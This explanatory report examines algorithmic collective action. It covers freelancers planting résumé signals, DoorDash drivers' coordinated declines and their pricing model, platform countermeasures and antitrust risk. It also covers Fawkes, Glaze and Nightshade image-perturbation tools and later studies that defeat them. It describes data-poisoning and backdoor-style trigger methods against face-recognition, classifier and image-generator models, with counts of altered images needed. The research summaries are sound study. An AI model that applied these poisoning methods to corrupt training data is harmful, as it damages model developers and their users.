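Solanki and colleagues found no evidence that any company uses differential privacy for this purpose, though companies have cited privacy to justify shutting out competitors. Differential privacy also protects the campaign's members. A freelancer who joins a campaign against the platform she depends on has reason to want her record hard to trace, so she may prefer stronger privacy even though the campaign then needs more people.

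### From the simulation to a platform

In all of these studies, researchers trained models on existing or synthetic records, and none of them acted on a platform that was tagging or ranking real applicants. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) mentions a running list of real collective efforts, kept by Dorothee Sigg and colleagues, in which platform workers appear several times. Such efforts show that workers can coordinate, but to test the bound, researchers would also need the classifier's results after retraining and the collective's share of the training data. Outsiders would seldom know that share.

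The share is hard to know because a platform need not train on everything it collects. It may use only older résumés, or only those of freelancers who have completed a job. It may also clean the text first. A program can easily find and delete a dash after every 20 words, and the theory assumes that nobody does so. Or the platform may not train on its users' résumés at all. As Solanki and colleagues note, developers increasingly adapt a model that someone else has trained. If a platform simply gives each résumé to such a model with instructions to list the skills, the freelancers have no training to influence. They could still change what they submit, which would be a deployment-time action, but a symbol that no model had learned to connect with a skill would have no effect.

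The simulations also leave out the wait before the platform retrains its model. A freelancer who changes her tag to "software developer" today has a misleading profile until then, and she may lose suitable work. If the platform retrains again a year later, the collective has to keep its signal in the data or lose the effect. The strongest theoretical results assume that the collective can see the model after every training step and choose new data in response, which a group of freelancers could hardly do.

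The members must trust one another as well, partly because outsiders can benefit from what they do. Hardt and colleagues describe the incentive with a simple model. Joining costs each person c, and someone who stays out still gets a fraction γ of the benefit. Joining is worthwhile only if

S(α) − c > γS(α), or S(α) > c/(1 − γ)

Suppose complete success is worth 1, joining takes away 0.2, and outsiders get half the benefit. People should then join once the success rate passes 40%. After that the collective can sustain itself, but some people have to join at a loss to get it there. If outsiders get 90% of the benefit, the threshold rises to 200%, which is impossible to reach, so nobody who is purely self-interested will join.

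A planted signal is close to the second case, because it works for anyone who knows it. Members could reduce free-riding by keeping the signal secret, which would also make it harder for the platform to filter out. But the instructions have to be exact, as the experiments with careless members show, and they have to go to a hundred or more people, any of whom could pass them to the platform. A trade union or an established association might manage this better than strangers on a forum, since its members have other reasons to stay on good terms.

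### Groups with no grievance

The bound applies whether or not a collective deserves to succeed. A company that pays people to post favourable reviews is coordinating data to change a ranking. Researchers studied this practice, known as shilling, long before anyone wrote about algorithmic collective action. Fans do something similar without pay. Karan and colleagues cite Taylor Swift fans who shared tips in 2021 for making an old album disappear when she released a new recording of it. Planting a signal closely resembles what security researchers call a backdoor attack, in which an attacker trains a model to respond to a hidden trigger.

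Hardt and colleagues describe their approach as "decidedly not adversarial", because people are legitimately pursuing their own interests with their own data. That is a fair description of a freelancer who changes the punctuation in her résumé, but it fits less well if she also gives herself a tag for a skill she lacks, which is the version that needed fewer than 125 people. Karan and colleagues object to security researchers calling anyone who acts on a system an attacker, since this assumes that the system is worth defending. They also accept that some groups will use the same findings for worse ends, and want platforms to be more open so that others can spot them.

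Openness would help a platform's users distinguish a campaign by misclassified freelancers from one by an agency selling false credentials. The classifier can't make that distinction, and neither can a filter that looks only for unusual symbols. A platform that installs such a filter to keep out the agency will block the freelancers too.

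## Delivery drivers declining low-paid orders

In 2019 drivers for DoorDash, the largest food-delivery company in the United States, began collectively refusing low-paid orders because they believed the app would offer each refused order to the next driver for more money. This deployment-time action works through the company's pricing rule, whereas the freelancers' method works only if a platform retrains its classifier on their résumés.

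### The $7 rule

Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, two drivers in Pennsylvania's Lehigh Valley, met in 2015 while waiting for Uber passengers at the airport. As Uber cut its rates, they tried other apps and noticed that when one driver declined a DoorDash order, another got it for slightly more. DoorDash treats its drivers as independent contractors, who may refuse any order. The two men reasoned that enough refusals would create a minimum price. In October 2019 they started a Facebook group, #DeclineNow, and urged members to reject every order under $7. DoorDash's minimum was then $3, according to Bloomberg News' *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021).

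Drivers usually say that the pay offered for an order rises by about $0.25 after each refusal. Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay* reported that the group had more than 26,000 members, and Bloomberg News reported 40,000. Either figure is under 1% of the 6 million drivers DoorDash reported in 2022, but the national share matters little because an order goes only to nearby drivers. Joining the Facebook group also does not mean that a driver declines orders.

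Drivers complained that many orders cost them money, since they pay for their own fuel and repairs. A 2020 survey by the campaign group Working Washington, based on just over 200 reports from drivers, found that drivers lost money on nearly a third of orders after basic expenses.

DoorDash replied that drivers are always free to reject orders but that coordinated declining slows deliveries. Its own explanation of pay partly supports the campaign. According to *How Is Your Dasher Paid?*, orders that are less popular with drivers carry higher base pay, which is the company's contribution before tips. The page doesn't specify whether base pay rises after each refusal, or by how much.

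Some drivers objected to the campaign. Amy Lee, who drives near Dallas and runs a website for gig workers, said that fuel costs, local rates and the number of orders vary too much for one national minimum. A member of the group told Vice that $7 was only a minimum and that a ten-mile trip should pay more. Lee also accused the group of publicly humiliating people who disagreed. Moderators suspended members who questioned the $7 rule. One moderator, Josie Lindström, said she had suspended hundreds because the plan would fail unless everyone joined in. She later left, calling the atmosphere toxic. Veena Dubal, a law professor who studies gig work, thought the shaming might have contributed to whatever success the group had, since people seldom stick to such a plan when breaking it has no consequences.

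### The drivers' own comparison

Lee nevertheless concluded that selective declining works, and published the results of a comparison by another group of drivers. Some accepted every order and others declined the poor ones, for a little over nine hours each.

| | Accepted everything | Declined selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per mile | $0.68 | $1.26 |
| Pay per hour, before costs | $12.41 | $21.15 |
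| Pay per hour, less $0.575 a mile | about $1.90 | about $11.50 |

The last row applies the US tax authority's mileage allowance at the time, which #DeclineNow used to set its rates. By that measure, the drivers who accepted every order earned almost nothing.

*Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) cites this comparison as evidence that the strategy works, but it is weak evidence for a collective effect. Nine hours is short enough for a few large tips to change the result, and the published account doesn't specify who the drivers were or whether they worked in the same places at the same times. More importantly, the comparison tests whether one driver earns more by being choosy. A choosy driver can earn more by taking the best orders and leaving the rest to others, even if the total paid to drivers stays the same. Testing the campaign's theory would require comparing what all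 the drivers in an area earned before and after many of them began declining low-paid orders.

James Farrar, who campaigns for gig workers, wrote in 2023 that someone in Britain had repeatedly refused one job on the delivery app Deliveroo while the offer rose by 52% over 90 minutes, from £6.04 to £9.20. This is a single case, and the increase was small for the time it took.

### How refusals raise the price

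Sigg and colleagues built a mathematical model of the campaign. An order starts at base pay r, and the app offers it to a random waiting driver. Participants decline any offer below the threshold τ, while other drivers accept any offer. After each refusal, the app raises the pay by δ and again picks a waiting driver at random, until someone accepts. The order therefore needs Z = (τ − r)/δ refusals to reach the threshold.

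If q is the share of waiting drivers who take part, it is also the chance that any one offer goes to a participant. The expected pay for an order is

r + δ(q + q² + … + q^Z)

and the chance that a participant ends up with the order is q^(Z+1), because every offer, including the last, has to go to a participant.

Suppose base pay is $3, the threshold is $7 and each refusal adds $0.25. The order then needs 16 refusals to reach $7.

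| Waiting drivers who take part | Expected pay | Chance that a participant gets the order |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $3.25 | less than 1 in 100,000 |
| 90% | $4.83 | 17% |
| 99% | $6.68 | 84% |

When half the waiting drivers take part, half of all orders go to someone who accepts $3, and another quarter go for $3.25 after one refusal. Hardly any get near $7. Even when 90% take part, drivers outside the campaign take 83% of the orders, at an average of $4.40. These drivers get a better price without declining anything, and the researchers call this extra pay the spillover.

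Drivers who decline low-paid orders spend more time waiting while others are out delivering, so they make up a larger share of waiting drivers than of all drivers. If half of an area's drivers join in, they may make up well over half of those waiting. This larger share helps push the price up, but it also reflects how little work participants are getting.

### Too many drivers

Whether joining pays depends mainly on the number of drivers relative to the available work. In their simulations, Sigg and colleagues set base pay at $4 and the cost of a six-mile trip at $3.60. One order arrives every minute and takes 30 minutes to deliver, so 30 drivers can handle all the orders. The researchers took most of these values from news reports, drivers' forums and the Working Washington survey, but had to guess the number of orders.

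A rough calculation from the model gives the following hourly earnings after costs if half the drivers take part. (The sums are small because the model covers only low-paid orders.)

| Drivers available | If nobody declines | Participant | Non-participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $0.80 | $6.80 | $0.80 |
| 60 | $0.40 | about $1 | a little over $2 |
| 150 | $0.16 | under $0.01 | about $0.65 |

With 20 drivers, at most one is waiting at any time. If that driver is a participant, the app keeps offering her the same order until the pay reaches $7. The researchers prove that when drivers are scarce, joining always raises a driver's earnings and drivers who stay out gain nothing. With 60 drivers, everyone earns more than before, but those who stay out gain the most. With 150, participants earn almost nothing, because someone willing to take less is nearly always waiting.

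They also prove that drivers' average earnings rise regardless of the size of the campaign or the number of drivers. This follows almost directly from their assumptions, since in their model refusals don't reduce the number of deliveries and can only raise the pay for each. In practice, a customer whose dinner is late may cancel, and a company that pays more per delivery may charge more and lose orders. Their result for when drivers are scarce also assumes that the app will go back to a driver who has just refused and offer her more, but Levy and Kanelopoulos had seen the better offer go to someone else.

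When there are more drivers than the work requires, joining the campaign benefits a driver only if the surplus is small and the campaign is large. If the drivers outside the campaign are too few to deliver everything, the pay for some orders has to rise to $7. With 60 drivers and work for 30, that requires fewer than 30 non-participants, so more than half the drivers must join. Drivers benefited from joining somewhat smaller campaigns when the researchers let the app choose from only the ten nearest drivers, which is probably more realistic.

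Large surpluses of drivers are common in this kind of work. One study the researchers cite counted 200 to 650 ride-hailing drivers for fewer than 75 jobs in a large Asian city. A small group also has much less influence over a fixed pricing rule than the freelancers had over the résumé classifier.

The researchers suggest that participants reduce the surplus by working in shifts. Suppose 45 of the 60 drivers join and divide into three shifts of 15. With the 15 non-participants, 30 drivers are available at any time, exactly enough for the work. Drivers stop competing for orders, and participants can get $7 for each one. In the simulations, shifts worked well for large collectives. A small collective would barely reduce the surplus, and working in shifts would leave it with fewer people declining orders at any moment.

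The model assumes that orders arrive at the same rate all day. Real demand peaks at lunch and dinner, so a participant on an off-peak shift would have little to deliver. Shifts also require much more organisation than telling drivers to press "decline". The researchers propose an app to coordinate working hours and build trust, but they have not tested the shifts with drivers.

### Logging off together

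Another method, used by Uber and Lyft drivers, relies on surge pricing, the automatic rise in fares when an app detects too few drivers for the demand. Drivers in one area log off at the same time, the app registers a shortage and raises fares, and the drivers log back on to take the higher-priced trips. Sigg and colleagues collected 30 cases of algorithmic collective action, including one from 2019 in which drivers did this at Reagan National Airport, near Washington.

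Logging off has an advantage over declining orders because the drivers who create the shortage can collect the higher fare themselves. A driver who declines an order raises the pay only for whoever is offered it next, so she depends on other drivers to do the same for her. A log-off can also be over quickly, and drivers waiting at an airport can see whether the others there are taking part.

A driver can still free-ride by staying online and taking the first expensive trip while the others are logged off. Passengers pay the surge fare, including those who have just landed and have no other way home, whereas the company initially covers the extra pay for a refused delivery.

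Many log-offs are ordinary strikes rather than attempts to raise a fare. *Resilience through resistance*, by Williams and Rani of the International Labour Organization, cites a count of protests by platform workers up to January 2020. Digital strikes and log-offs made up 38.1% of them, a slightly larger share than street demonstrations, but only a small percentage of workers took part.

### How platforms respond

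Platforms can change the rule that drivers are using. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how they do so. It is based on 37 interviews, held between July 2023 and April 2024, with 17 current and former managers at ten food and grocery delivery platforms.

On one platform, couriers had been rejecting orders to push up the fee. The company capped the fee at £45 per order, and if couriers kept refusing an order for 15 minutes, it told the customer that nobody was available. These limits could vary by city. A company would hardly need a cap if refusals didn't raise fees, so the cap is better evidence for the drivers' theory than their own pay comparison, at least on that platform.

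The £45 ceiling would not stop a campaign for a $7 minimum, but the time limit might. In the example with $3 base pay, an order needs 16 refusals to reach $7. If each driver took a minute to refuse, the app would stop offering the order before its pay reached $7.

Managers also described escalating penalties for behaviour they regarded as gaming or fraud: a notice, a warning, a temporary block and then a permanent one. They had other measures for strikes, including software that removes restaurants from the app when couriers are scarce. One manager said a strike just before Valentine's Day cost "peanuts", about 13,000.

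Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that workers often improve the system they are resisting by finding weaknesses that the company then fixes. The fixes also restrict couriers who never took part. Open strikes sometimes led to talks with the company, but covert tactics rarely did. These findings rest on what managers chose to tell researchers. They don't show what couriers earned before a company closed a loophole, so a tactic that raised pay for a year may still have been worthwhile.

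DoorDash has several features that make declining less attractive, although it may have introduced them for other reasons. In 2021 drivers who accepted at least 70% of offers could qualify for "Top Dasher" status, while Levy was rejecting about 99%. The current scheme, described in DoorDash's *Overall Dasher Rating*, combines acceptance rate with five other measures, including punctuality and customer ratings. Drivers may still decline any offer, but those with a higher status get priority for all offers, especially the best-paid ones.

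In a pilot of this scheme, acceptance rate counted for 25 points out of 100 and the top status required 75, according to DoorDash's *How Our Latest Pilot Aims to Make Our Rewards Program Even More Flexible*. A driver who scored nothing for acceptance would have needed full marks on everything else to reach the top status. Priority could also weaken the campaign directly. The model assumes that the app picks a waiting driver at random. If the app instead offers orders first to drivers who usually accept, one of them will probably take the order at base pay, and its price will never rise.

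Hidden tips make it harder to know which orders to refuse. In November 2019, a month after #DeclineNow began, DoorDash told drivers that it would show only a guaranteed minimum for each order. An order displayed at $13 could pay $20. DoorDash said this was fairer because more drivers would have a chance at valuable orders. Some drivers used an old version of the Android app that still showed the full amount. Others used Para, an app that showed drivers more about their pay, until DoorDash moved to block it, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2023).

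DoorDash has also changed the starting price of orders. Drivers quoted in KQED's *Why some DoorDash drivers are on strike* complained that the lowest base pay had fallen from $3 to $2. DoorDash's *Your Door to Reliable Paydays* still lists $2 as the minimum. In the worked example, an order starting at $2 would need 20 refusals to reach $7. With 90% of waiting drivers taking part, expected pay would fall from $4.83 to $3.98, wiping out nearly half of the campaign's gain. Drivers can also choose a guaranteed hourly rate for the time they spend on deliveries, which leaves no price per order for them to raise by refusing.

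Pay that varies by driver would be even harder to influence, because one driver's refusal might not raise the next driver's offer. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has asked Uber and other companies how they use personal data to set individual prices and workers' pay, according to Law360's *FTC Probes Delta, Uber, Others Over Data-Driven Pricing*.

### Drivers who need the money

Williams and Rani describe how platforms make it difficult for a driver who finds the pay too low to work elsewhere. Platforms attract workers with bonuses and flexible hours, often at a loss that investors cover, and tighten control once workers depend on them. By then a worker may have left her old trade, or the platform's low prices may have damaged it. Migrants may have few alternatives, because other employers don't recognise their qualifications or require a language they don't speak well.

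Declining orders also has risks for drivers. Many workers told the International Labour Organization that they couldn't refuse requests without harming their ratings, and that they could then lose bonuses, future work or even their accounts. In its surveys, 15% of delivery workers had had an account deactivated at some point, though not necessarily for refusing orders.

Drivers who need cash also find it hard to wait for a better offer. Mission Local (2022) followed Rondu Gantt, a DoorDash driver in San Francisco, who began the day with a strategy for choosing orders but abandoned it within hours and rushed to earn whatever he could. A driver with savings or another job can hold out longer, so the people who most need higher pay may be the least able to take part.

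Companies can add to the pressure by recruiting. Dubal observed that they offer bonuses to new drivers, who act as strikebreakers without knowing about the campaign. In *What if gig workers could train the algorithms that determine their pay?* (McCarty Carino, 2021), Lindsey Cameron, a management professor who has driven for Uber, thought the tactic could work in a small area such as the Lehigh Valley until the company brought in more drivers or changed the app. Her view fits the model, in which adding drivers turns a worthwhile refusal into lost time.

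### Minimum pay and a drivers' union

A legal minimum avoids free-riding because no driver can undercut it. New York City has set a minimum pay rate for app delivery workers. It also adopted tipping rules, due to take effect on 26 January 2026, that could raise their earnings by $390 million a year if the apps offered the same tipping options as they do elsewhere. Uber Eats and DoorDash sued to stop the rules, according to the *Delivery Worker Tipping Report* by DCWP, the city department that enforces them.

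Massachusetts has given drivers a way to bargain without becoming employees. In May 2026 it certified the App Drivers Union. *Two Paths for Rideshare Organizing* (Fong, 2026) treats the certification as a test of whether drivers who aren't employees can organise successfully. Organisers estimate that the union represents roughly 70,000 Uber and Lyft drivers. It can negotiate for all of them at once, so it doesn't need to persuade each driver to refuse the next low-paid trip.

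Federal policy has moved in the companies' favour. On 19 November 2026 the Labor Department announced a rule for deciding who is an employee under federal wage law. The rule, which takes effect on 22 January 2027, gives most weight to the company's control over the worker and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss (Gayed, 2026, *The DOL Just Flipped Its Contractor Test Back*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) welcomed it as making it easier for businesses to hire contractors with confidence. The law's minimum wage protects employees, so a driver classified as a contractor under the rule has more reason to look for other ways to raise her pay.

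### The risk of price-fixing

Contractor status allows drivers to decline orders, but it also exposes them to competition law. Competing businesses generally may not agree on a minimum price. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and the Labor Cartel*, explains that workers who jointly refuse to work until their pay goes up are doing much the same thing in principle as manufacturers who refuse to sell below a certain price. American courts once used the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, to break strikes. Congress responded with exemptions for organised labour, though the Supreme Court at first read them narrowly.

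It is unclear whether those exemptions cover gig workers. In January 2025 the FTC (2025) said in a policy statement that competition law does not stop them from organising for better pay and conditions. It said the exemption doesn't depend on whether a company calls its workers contractors, but acknowledged that gig workers face a "patchwork of cases". A commentary from the Federalist Society's *Parting Shots* objects that this reading contradicts about a hundred years of case law. The statement described how the agency would enforce the law, but it did not bind the courts, and a later commission could change it.

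A driver who decides alone to refuse anything under $7 is making an ordinary business decision. The legal risk comes from agreeing with others to do so, and #DeclineNow left plenty of evidence of an agreement, including a published minimum and suspensions for members who questioned it. A planned log-off to raise fares could look worse, because passengers pay the difference. DoorDash could also act without going to court. Its platform policy lets drivers decline any offer, but also lets the company deactivate anyone who deliberately impairs the platform's functioning. The policy leaves unclear whether thousands of coordinated refusals would count.

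There appears to be no reported competition case against members of #DeclineNow, so the risk may be mostly theoretical, but a driver could hardly afford to defend the first one. Legal scholars are still debating how to change the law. *Fight Fire With Fire?* (Melamid, 2026) describes Steven Salop's proposal to let small firms negotiate prices jointly with a dominant company, under the supervision of an agency such as the FTC. Thomas Lambert agrees that the present ban is too strict in such cases, but doubts that a regulator could know in advance how much bargaining power to allow. *Hafiz on an Institution-Focused Labor Exemption* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) presents work on the labour exemption in which Hiba Hafiz argues that workers not covered by employment law are often the most vulnerable to a buyer's power over their pay.

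## Altered images against face recognition and style imitation

Someone who alters her photographs before posting them may be able to protect herself alone, whereas a driver who declines a low-paid order depends on other drivers to do the same. Companies and hobbyists collect pictures from the web to train face-recognition systems and image generators, often without asking. Researchers at the University of Chicago have built three free tools that add a perturbation, a small deliberate change, to a picture so that a model trained on it learns something false. Fawkes (2020) hides a person's face from recognition systems, Glaze (2023) protects an artist's style from imitation, and Nightshade (2024) corrupts what an image generator learns about a subject such as dogs.

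All three target a model's training and give the user only one attempt, whereas someone who alters an image for a model already in use can see the result and try again.

### Fawkes and the wrong face

A face-recognition system turns each photo into a long list of numbers, called features, that describe the face. Photos of the same person should produce similar lists. The system compares a new photo's features with those stored for known people and usually picks the closest match.

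In an invented example with a single feature, Alice's photos score about 20, Beth's about 35 and a stranger's about 90. Fawkes changes the pixels in Alice's photos until they score about 85, although people still see Alice in them. A company that collects the photos learns that Alice scores 85. When a street camera later records her real face at 20, the closest match is Beth.

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, describe this as a search for the change δ that

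- makes the distance between Φ(x + δ) and Φ(x_T) as small as possible,
- while the visible change stays below a limit, ρ.

Here x is Alice's photo, x_T is a photo of the stranger, and Φ is the part of the model that produces the features. Fawkes picks a stranger whose features are very unlike Alice's. It can work even if the company's database doesn't include the stranger, but the database must contain enough other people that one of them matches an unaltered photo of Alice more closely than the false Alice does. In one test, protection was 68% when the database contained only two people and over 99% when it contained more than six.

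The researchers also tried Fawkes on three commercial services. They uploaded 50 altered photos of one co-author as training data and then tested each service on 32 unaltered ones. This was the share of test photos that each service failed to recognise:

| Service, in 2020 | No protection | Ordinary version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
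| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The stronger version computed its changes on a model the researchers had trained to resist small perturbations, which made the changes work on more systems. The perfect score on three services came from only one person's face.

Fawkes can protect one person without anyone else's help if she controls nearly all the photos of herself. When more than 15% of a user's photos were unaltered, protection fell below 39%. For someone with 40 photos online, seven unaltered photos taken by friends would exceed that limit. Shan and colleagues suggest opening a second account under another name and filling it with pictures whose features resemble her real face. In their example, the system would then mistake Alice for the invented "Carol".

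The mistake can also harm someone else. If the police are looking for the woman on the street camera, Beth may have to explain where she was.

### Glaze and the wrong style

An image generator produces pictures from written descriptions. To imitate a particular artist, someone can download a public generator, such as Stable Diffusion, and train it further on about 20 of the artist's works. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) found in *Glaze* that this further training, called fine-tuning, took less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card.

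Fawkes worked poorly against this kind of imitation. A generator's features describe objects, colours and layout as well as style, and Fawkes used most of its permitted change on features other than style. Glaze therefore begins by making a copy of the artwork in a very different style. A realistic portrait might be redone in the style of Van Gogh, with the same sitter in the same pose. Glaze then slightly alters the original until its features resemble the copy's. Since the two pictures differ mainly in style, most of the alteration affects style. A generator fine-tuned on the altered works associates the artist's name with a blend of her style and Van Gogh's.

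The researchers asked artists to compare imitations with originals and rate how well Glaze had protected the style. The artists judged the protection successful in about 93% of ratings, compared with 4.6% for imitations of unprotected works. The figure was still 87% when only a quarter of an artist's works were altered. The researchers also uploaded altered works to scenario.gg, a commercial service that trained models on customers' pictures, and the figure there was 92%.

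The people who gave these ratings had a stake in the result. Shan and colleagues recruited them through professional artists' networks, and 88% of the artists surveyed said they would like to use the tool. An ugly imitation also counted as a success for Glaze, which is reasonable if the artist is worried about losing customers.

A single artist can benefit from Glaze because the imitator needs her works in particular, but the unprotected works she has already posted are a problem. If she has 100 of these online and posts 25 protected pictures a year, it will take 16 months for protected pictures to make up a quarter of the total, the share that the researchers tested. An imitator could also choose only the old ones. Shan and colleagues accept that established artists remain exposed in this way.

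### Nightshade and the wrong concept

Nightshade is meant to affect the image generator that everyone uses, not one imitator's copy of it. The user picks two unrelated concepts, such as "dog" and "cat", and the tool alters photos of dogs until their features resemble those of typical cat pictures. People still see dogs in the photos, and the captions still describe dogs. A generator trained on enough of these pictures will draw a cat when someone asks for a dog.

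Surprisingly few pictures are needed. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) examined a collection of 600 million captioned images and found that over 92% of concepts each appeared in less than 0.04% of the captions, or fewer than 240,000. The altered dog pictures therefore only have to outweigh ordinary pictures of dogs and similar animals, not the whole collection. The freelancers' rare symbol worked for a similar reason. The altered pictures also all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary dog pictures vary a great deal.

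The researchers updated three existing generators with 100,000 new images each and added altered pictures. With 50 altered pictures of a concept, the generator failed to draw it 70–80% of the time, and with 200 it failed more than 84% of the time. A similar result had taken about 750 pictures when only the captions were wrong, and a filter could easily spot the mismatch.

The damage spread to related words, so a user could not avoid it by asking for a "puppy". In Stable Diffusion XL, then the newest version, 100 altered pictures had these effects:

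| Distance from the targeted concept | Concepts in the group | Failed pictures |
|---|---|---|
| The concept itself | 1 | 85% |
| Very close | 5 | 76% |
| Close | 13 | 69% |
| Fairly distant | 52 | 22% |
| Distant | 1,929 | 5% |

The 5% for distant concepts is within the normal range, since the classifier rejected up to 8% of pictures from undamaged generators.

Shan and colleagues also damaged a generator as a whole by targeting 250 concepts with 100 altered pictures each, after which it did worse on standard measures than a system from 2017. But they mixed those 25,000 pictures with only 100,000 ordinary ones, so one in five was altered, a far larger share than a developer collecting from the whole web is likely to encounter.

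Nightshade needs many participants for another reason. An artist can't know which of her pictures a developer will collect, and if developers respond by paying for licences, artists who never used the tool also benefit. The freelancers and drivers faced the same free-riding problem. TechSpot's *Nightshade, a free tool to poison AI data scraping, is now available* reports that Glaze can serve an individual, while Nightshade works best when a group uses it against a particular model. Nightshade also doesn't protect the user's own style, and its download page (2024) advises artists at risk of imitation not to post pictures treated with Nightshade alone.

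### How many pictures a larger model would need

The figure of about 100 pictures comes from updating generators with 100,000 images, and it may not hold for a larger training run. In a separate test, the researchers trained a generator from scratch on a million images and varied the amount of ordinary material. The number of altered pictures needed rose in proportion to the number of ordinary pictures related to the concept, averaging 2% of that number.

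If that proportion held for a generator trained from scratch on the collection of 600 million, the numbers would be much larger:

| Concept | Related pictures in the collection | Altered pictures needed, at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Anime | 216,000 | about 4,300 |
| Dragon | 624,000 | about 12,500 |
| Portrait | 19.7 million | about 394,000 |

A few hundred illustrators together might manage the dragons, but probably not the portraits. This estimate extrapolates far beyond what the researchers tested, so it gives only a rough idea of scale.

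Generators appear to be more vulnerable during updates. The three existing generators had already learned from an average of 986,000 pictures related to each concept, yet about 100 altered pictures in a small update were enough to override what they had learned. A developer who regularly updates a model with fresh pictures from the web is therefore more exposed than the table suggests. Even after further training on 200,000 ordinary images, a generator in which a concept had been spoiled with 500 altered pictures still failed 84% of the time.

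In the first tests, the researchers computed the changes on the same generator they were trying to affect, which artists usually can't do with a commercial model. When they altered 200 pictures using one generator and trained a different one on them, imitation failed 72% to 90% of the time, so artists don't need to know exactly which model a developer has.

### A posted image cannot be revised

The main objection to these tools is that the user has to act first. She chooses a perturbation before she posts a picture, and she can't change the copy a company makes of it. The company can keep that copy for years and decide later how to train on it. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that a perturbation has to work against every future model, while the company needs only one model that resists it.

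They tested this on Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, using more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. The tools worked against an older recognition model, which misidentified protected people 55–77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected people. But anyone can download the tools, including the company. When the researchers used them to alter photos of other people and trained the model on these photos, it recognised protected people as accurately as everyone else.

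A company can overcome these tools without knowing anything about them by waiting for newer recognition models. Fawkes version 1.0, released in April 2021, completely defeated the recognition model it was designed against but failed against MagFace, a model published a month earlier. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a recognition model that the researchers built from CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI had released in January 2021.

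Updating the tool does not protect earlier photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues altered half of a person's photos with the original Fawkes and half with version 1.0. The model that version 1.0 had defeated misidentified her only 6% of the time, because it could identify her from the photos altered with the original version. A single unaltered photo also did much to restore recognition. In the earlier example, one unaltered picture labelled "Alice" with a score of 22 would be closer to her real face than Beth's pictures, which score 35.

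The company could train only on photos taken before the tools existed. Faces change slowly, so a model that has learned someone's face at 20 can still recognise it at 30. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore reject the idea of an arms race, since a better tool would protect only new photos and the company already has the old ones. They argue that only legislation can restrict such systems.

They also found that a detector could identify altered photos with 99.8% accuracy by two standard measures. Using altered photos might therefore also draw police attention to people who try to avoid recognition.

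The objection is less severe for artists. In the Glaze survey, 81% said their style had changed over their careers, and half of those were less worried about imitations of their old work. For them, protecting new work has some value even if their old work can no longer be protected. The objection applies almost as strongly to artists with a settled style as it does to people trying to avoid face recognition.

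### Later tests of Glaze and Nightshade

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two other tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 18 works by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. People then compared an imitation based on protected works with one based on unprotected works, without knowing what the artists thought of either. A score of 50% meant the tool made no difference, and a score near 0% meant it worked very well.

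Glaze did worse than expected even before the researchers tried to bypass it. When they used a standard fine-tuning program that differed slightly from the one in the original tests, people preferred the imitation based on protected works 30% of the time. The researchers calculated that the original results implied a rate of at most 10%. With the most effective of four ways of bypassing the protection, the median rate was above 40% for each tool. The method required no new technology and worked about as well on contemporary artists as on historical ones.

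An imitator who chose the best of four attempts for each picture did better than someone working from unprotected art, but the comparison favours the imitator because the other person had only one attempt. A score of 50% doesn't mean that an imitation was good. In many cases where artists seemed protected, the generator couldn't copy their style even from unprotected works.

Hönig and colleagues used paid online workers as judges because most of the artists they approached were reluctant to join a study that might expose the tools' weaknesses. Artists would probably notice more differences. But the workers are more like the people who might buy an imitation, so their opinion matters for an artist's income.

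Nightshade faced a similar test a year later. Its makers had tried several filters against it in 2023. One, which checked whether picture and caption matched, caught 47% of altered pictures and wrongly rejected 10% of ordinary ones. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the public tools to produce examples and trained a detector on them. In the test, it caught 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and rejected no ordinary ones.

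If a developer used the older filter on a collection of a million ordinary pictures and 1,000 altered ones, it would miss 530 altered pictures and throw away 100,000 ordinary ones. LightShed would probably make neither kind of error if it did as well outside the test. It can also remove the perturbation, so the developer could train on the altered pictures too. Foerster and colleagues report that the approach also works on Glaze. Foerster said in a University of Cambridge announcement that artists who use tools like Nightshade are still at risk of developers training on their work without consent.

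### The tool makers' replies

The Glaze team confirmed that the attack that Hönig and colleagues tested had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. It replied that removing the protection often damages the picture as well, especially faces and textured or high-contrast art. Work with flat colours and little texture is more vulnerable. The team then released version 2.1, which it described as stronger but probably not perfect.

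The two groups disagree more deeply about whether imperfect protection is worth having. The Glaze team compares its tool to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful although attackers sometimes get past them, and expects artists to protect their pictures again after each update. The comparison is only partly right, because an updated Glaze can't protect a picture that someone has already downloaded, while an updated virus scanner still protects the same computer. The update can help with new work and old work that nobody has copied yet.

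Nightshade's makers defend it differently, saying that the aim is "not to break models" but to make training on unlicensed data more expensive (quoted in MediaNama, 2024). Developers can ignore an artist's request not to train on her work, and she has no reliable way to find out whether they did. If training on her pictures might damage the model, developers have a reason to respect her request or pay for a licence.

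Whether this works depends on the price of filtering. Suppose a developer wants 100 million pictures, a licence costs 10 cents per picture, and checking a picture for alterations costs a hundredth of a cent. Licences would cost $10 million and checking only $10,000, so the threat of damage would add little to the cost of taking the pictures without a licence. It would add much more if filters were unreliable, as they were in the 2023 tests, because the developer might still have to go back to an older version of the model.

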